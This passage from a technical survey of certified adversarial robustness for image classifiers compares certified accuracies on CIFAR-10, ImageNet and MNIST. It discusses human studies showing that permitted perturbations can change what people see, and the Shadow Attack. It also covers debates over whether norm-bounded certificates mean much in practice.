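| CIFAR-10 | $\ell_\infty$ 8/255 | up to 8 | SortNet | 54.8% | 40.4% |
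| CIFAR-10 | 0.14 | 0.65 | Orthogonal layers | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.28 | 1.3 | Orthogonal layers | 92.7% | 68.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.42 | 1.9 | Orthogonal layers | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 2.3 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 4.6 | Smoothing | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| ImageNet | 0.14 | 0.08 | Orthogonal layers | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 0.29 | Smoothing | 79% | 74% |
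| ImageNet | 1 | 0.58 | Orthogonal layers | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | 1 | 0.58 | Smoothing | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet | 2 | 1.2 | Smoothing | 68% | 40% |
| ImageNet | 3 | 1.7 | Smoothing | 68% | 29% |

The smoothing results come from small samples of 500 CIFAR-10 images and 100 ImageNet images. With 100 images, a result of 64% has a margin of error of about nine points. DensePure, an older diffusion-based method, reached a reported 67.0% accuracy at radius 1 and 42.2% at radius 2, so the ranking of the best ImageNet methods is uncertain.

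Networks keep much more accuracy under known attacks than verifiers can certify. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists a CIFAR-10 network that keeps 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255, almost 35 points above SortNet's certified accuracy. Part of the gap may come from attacks that nobody has found, and part comes from the difficulty of proof. The teacher network that Melis and colleagues used at 8/255 kept 42.0% accuracy under AutoAttack, yet the verifier could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The distilled network kept 36.7% under attack and the verifier could certify 35.8%, but clean accuracy fell from 73.6% to 53.7%.

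Some published "certified" accuracies aren't proven. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (Emmanouilidis, Ding and colleagues, 2026) reports 78.2% on CIFAR-10 at a Euclidean radius of 0.5, fifteen points above the smoothing result in the table. Its formula for the radius divides by a local Lipschitz constant of a pretrained network, estimated with a method called CLEVER. If this estimate is too low, the radius is too large. The figure is a useful estimate of robustness, but it doesn't belong in the same column as the other results.

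### When an attack changes what people see

People can notice changes to an image that are too small to change their minds about what it shows. The human studies described here measured what people said the images showed, so they don't give the size of the smallest change people can notice.

Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, studied CIFAR-10 at the maximum-norm budget of 8/255. They fitted curves that predict a network's robustness from its size and the amount and quality of its training data. The curves levelled off at about 90% accuracy under attack, even with unlimited computation and perfect data. One explanation was that some attacked images no longer show the object named in their label.

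To test this, the researchers used the 2,629 test images that their best network got wrong under AutoAttack. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions and rated their confidence as low or high. The three people then labelled the originals. Their accuracy was on average 25 points lower on the attacked versions, and each person's fell by at least 21 points.

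Bartoldson and colleagues assumed that people would correctly label the attacked versions of the other 7,371 test images. Average human accuracy on the whole attacked test set would then be 90.46%, close to the level at which the curves flatten. GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

An attacked image counted as valid if at least two of the four labellers labelled it correctly, or if one did so with high confidence. By this rule 727 images were invalid, about 7% of the test set. Some appeared to show an object of another class, and others no longer showed anything recognisable.

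The study is small, and its exact percentages deserve little weight. The labellers belonged to the research team, and they saw the attacked version of each image first, which may have helped them recognise the original later. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is also untested. But familiarity alone is unlikely to explain a drop of more than 20 points for every labeller, so changes of 8 steps per number probably do alter what people see in some CIFAR-10 images. The attack was designed to fool a network, and one designed to fool people might invalidate more images at the same budget.

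100% is therefore the wrong target for certified accuracy at 8/255, because a correct classifier should change its answer on some images. Such images don't explain why current certified accuracies are about 50 points below the estimated human level.

### Label changes inside a certified radius

On MNIST, certificates can cover clearly visible changes. Melis and colleagues certify 93.98% of the test digits at a maximum-norm budget of 0.3, which allows every pixel to change by up to about 76 of 255 brightness steps. Changes this large can alter which digit the image shows, and the network's certified answer would then be wrong because it stays the same.

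*Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with attacks that change the digit people see while the network keeps its original answer. Ordinary adversarial examples change the network's answer while people's answer stays the same.

Their automated attack takes a test digit and searches the training set for a similar digit of another class, allowing small rotations and shifts. It then changes the original towards that digit as far as the budget allows. Neither step uses the network. One of the researchers also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the budget.

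Forty people then labelled both altered and unaltered digits. An attack counted as successful if at least 70% of the evaluators agreed on a label that differed from the original.

| Maximum-norm budget | Automated attack | Altered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

All evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and over 90% agreed on each of the other two.

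Tramèr and colleagues tested a network that Huan Zhang and colleagues had certified in 2019 as 87% accurate at a budget of 0.4. On the 100 digits altered by the automated attack at that budget, the network gave the original label for 96%, consistent with the certificate, but agreed with people's labels on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, it agreed with people on 12%, about the rate of random guessing. The proof was correct, but it applied to the original labels, which no longer described many of the altered images.

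These results limit how much any certificate at these budgets can mean. If a permitted change makes people see a different digit, a network whose answer provably stays the same must be wrong about either the original or the altered version. At a budget of 0.3, such changes exist for about a quarter of the digits altered by hand, so a network can agree with people on every permitted version of at most roughly three quarters of them. At 0.4, that limit falls to about one digit in eight. The certified accuracy of 93.98% at 0.3 must therefore include many digits for which the guaranteed answer is wrong somewhere within the budget. The samples are small, but the gap between 93.98% and three quarters is much too large for sampling error to explain.

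A budget of 0.4 also allows a Euclidean change of up to 11.2, which is larger than the average MNIST training image's Euclidean norm of 9.21.

Robust training made this problem worse. When the attack at size 0.3 changed the label people gave an image, an undefended network gave the new label in 33% of cases, while a network trained against attacks of that size never gave it. Tramèr and colleagues also trained networks against attacks of various sizes and found that agreement with people fell as the size increased. Even networks trained against sizes below 0.1 agreed with people less often than the undefended network. Adding small rotations and shifts during training increased agreement, but not to the undefended network's level.

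Ordinary testing doesn't reveal the problem because MNIST contains few ambiguous digits. Its images are centred and straightened, so large gaps separate the classes in the dataset. A network can give the same answer across a gap and still classify every test image correctly, even though people would assign different labels to images inside that gap.

There is less evidence for colour images. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which maximum-norm changes of 25/255 reliably fooled people on CIFAR-10, and a pattern of size 16/255 that made a photograph of a cat look like a shower curtain print, another ImageNet class. Both sizes are larger than the budgets in the table of certified accuracies.

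### Why a norm is a poor measure of appearance

Tramèr and colleagues illustrate the mismatch with an ImageNet photograph of a goldfinch. One perturbation of Euclidean length 19 replaces the bird with a pineapple, but random noise of the same length is, in their judgement, imperceptible. For photographs of 224 to 256 pixels a side, this length averages 11 to 12 steps per colour value, on a scale of 0 to 255. The noise spreads the change over the whole photograph, while the replacement concentrates it on the bird.

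A network that is robust to every change of length 19 must still answer "goldfinch" when shown the pineapple. The largest ImageNet radius in the table of certified accuracies is 3, which is far too small to cover that change. Replacing a smaller object takes a smaller change. If replacing an object changes each of its colour values by about 0.3 on the scale from 0 to 1, a change of length 3 can replace an object of about 33 pixels, or a square roughly 6 pixels wide.

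A better distance would put every image that people give the same label as the original closer to it than any image they label differently. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task perfectly, because one could use it to classify any new image by finding the nearest labelled example.

Conversely, a change can be large in every common norm and still look natural. Darkening a CIFAR-10 image uniformly by 10 of the 255 brightness steps moves it by 2.17 in Euclidean distance and 10/255 in the maximum norm, beyond every CIFAR-10 radius in the table. The same darkening moves a 256-by-256-pixel photograph by about 17 in Euclidean distance.

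Ghiasi and colleagues (2020), in *Breaking certified defenses*, attacked certified networks with large but visually subtle changes to images. Their "Shadow Attack" causes the network to mislabel the altered image and the certification procedure to give the wrong label a large radius.

The two-class model used earlier shows how this is possible. For an input at $t=-4.6$, the model has 99% confidence in the correct label, and the certified radius is 4.6. An attacker who moves the input by 9.2 brings it to $t=4.6$, where the model has 99% confidence in the wrong label and the certified radius is again 4.6. Both certificates are true, because the first covers only moves of less than 4.6 and the second guarantees only that moves of that size from the new position won't change the wrong label.

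Ghiasi and colleagues accept that their attack doesn't invalidate the certificates, but they warn against reading a large radius as a sign that the label is correct. A user of a deployed system is especially likely to make this mistake, because the system receives only the altered image and computes the certificate around it.

### Whether attackers need to stay unnoticed

Limiting an attacker to small changes makes most sense if the attacker wants people not to notice them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Justin Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) is one of the best-known challenges to this way of modelling attackers. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) cites it among the works that question norm-bounded adversaries, and sets out two objections. The first is that the model is too weak, because real attackers have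 no reason to respect the limit. The second is that it is too strong, because it lets the adversary change the input in any direction, which requires complete control over the input.

Someone who wants to get a banned picture past an automatic filter can crop it, tint it or write across it, because they don't have to fool a person. Someone who can only put a sticker on a road sign can't choose the value of every pixel the camera records.

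Mangal and colleagues defend norm-bounded certification despite these objections. They describe robustness to small changes as a minimal requirement for using a model where security is critical, and as a basis for robustness to other kinds of change. They also argue that nobody can formally define "means the same to a person", so research needs a simpler substitute. In their view, certification also ends the cycle in which each new defence is followed by a stronger attack. But they acknowledge that few practitioners use certified defences and that the research's practical impact is unclear.

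The argument that robustness is a minimal requirement for a good classifier is convincing for small radii. An attacker who can make any change can also make a tiny one, so a model that fails on tiny changes is insecure whatever else the attacker can do. The argument fails once the radius is large enough to include changes of meaning. On MNIST at a radius of 0.4, keeping the answer constant is often a mistake, so robustness at that size can't be a minimal requirement.

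Mangal and colleagues also argue that, in theory, accuracy, robustness and efficient certification don't conflict if examples with different labels are far enough apart. The MNIST results show that a lot depends on where this condition holds, because it can hold for the dataset but not for the wider set of images that people can recognise.

In practice, robust networks still classify clean images less accurately than undefended ones. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained networks with undefended networks. The most robust CIFAR-10 network at a maximum-norm budget of 8/255 classifies 93.6% of clean images correctly, while the best undefended network reaches 99.5%. The certified networks in the table lose far more at that budget, with clean accuracies below 55%. These figures don't disprove a claim about what is possible in theory, but someone choosing a robust network today has to accept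 lower clean accuracy.

Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) make a more fundamental criticism in *Position*. A certificate measures the distance to the nearest input with a different predicted label, and if an attacker has already altered the input, that nearest input may be one the network classifies correctly. The certificate therefore can't be used to tell a clean input from an attacked one, and they argue that today's guarantees may provide "more security theater than actual security".

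A classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label a probability of 0.75 would have a certified radius of 0.34 on every image under randomised smoothing with $\sigma=0.5$. In a dataset with ten equally common classes, it would still be wrong 90% of the time.

Certified accuracy counts only images that are both correctly classified and robust, so the constant classifier would score 10%. The criticism applies to someone who sees a radius for a single new image and has no label to check the prediction against. Mangal and colleagues draw a related distinction between measuring certified accuracy on a test set and checking robustness while a system is in use, when the system can decline to answer if the check fails.

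Such a check is informative if the attacker's budget is known. If the attacker can move an image by at most $\varepsilon$, and the image that arrives has a certified radius of at least $\varepsilon$, then the original image lies within that radius. The network therefore gives both images the same label, although that label may be wrong. Cullen and colleagues accept that the prediction stays constant when the attacker respects the bound. They worry about attackers who exceed it, and about users who drop other protections because they trust the word "certified".

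They also argue that certificates can help an attacker. A certified radius shows where no successful attack exists, so an attacker who sees it can search elsewhere. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. This is a sensible precaution, but part of the appeal of certification is that the guarantee holds whatever the attacker knows, and a defence that depends on hiding certificates gives that up.

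### The 2018 guarantee on the same scale

Sinha and colleagues' guarantee covers only smaller perturbations than later guarantees do. The next table compares the highest accuracy the average-loss certificate could guarantee with the highest certified accuracies listed for smoothed networks in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*. The certificate's values assume the penalty from Sinha and colleagues' main MNIST experiment and a surrogate loss of zero, which is the best case.

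| Euclidean radius | Change per pixel (steps) | 2018 certificate, at best | Smoothed networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.3 | 97% | 99.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.6 | 87% | 98.2% |
| 1 | 9.1 | 47% | 93.0% |
| 1.25 | 11.4 | 17% | 92.0% |

The comparison favours the smoothed networks in one respect, because their certificates cover only the pointwise adversary, while the 2018 certificate also covers the distributional one. Against a pointwise adversary, certifying a radius for each image could bring the 2018 method closer to the smoothed networks. But the 2018 column also overstates the guarantee, because it assumes a surrogate loss of zero and a real network's loss is higher. In the maximum norm, the 2018 certificate can cover changes of at most 0.049 per pixel, about a sixth of the 0.3 at which Melis and colleagues certify 94% of digits.

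For deep networks on colour images, the radius guaranteed by the strict version of the 2018 certificate can be close to zero. The earlier example, with ten layers that can each double distances, gave a radius of 0.0013. On a CIFAR-10 image, that averages 0.006 steps for each number in the image, and an 8-bit image file can't store a change smaller than one step.

The average budget complicates the comparison with human vision because it doesn't limit how far any single image can move. A root-mean-square radius of 0.5 lets the adversary move 1% of the digits by a distance of 5, or about 46 steps per pixel. The 2018 certificate therefore covers large changes if they affect few images.

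Changes of that size can alter the digit that people see. Under the transport cost, the adversary can't change the recorded label, even if the label no longer fits the image. If an adversary turns an 8 into a convincing 3, the loss still penalises the model for answering "3". For these few images, the distributional guarantee has the same problem that Tramèr and colleagues found with certificates at large fixed radii.
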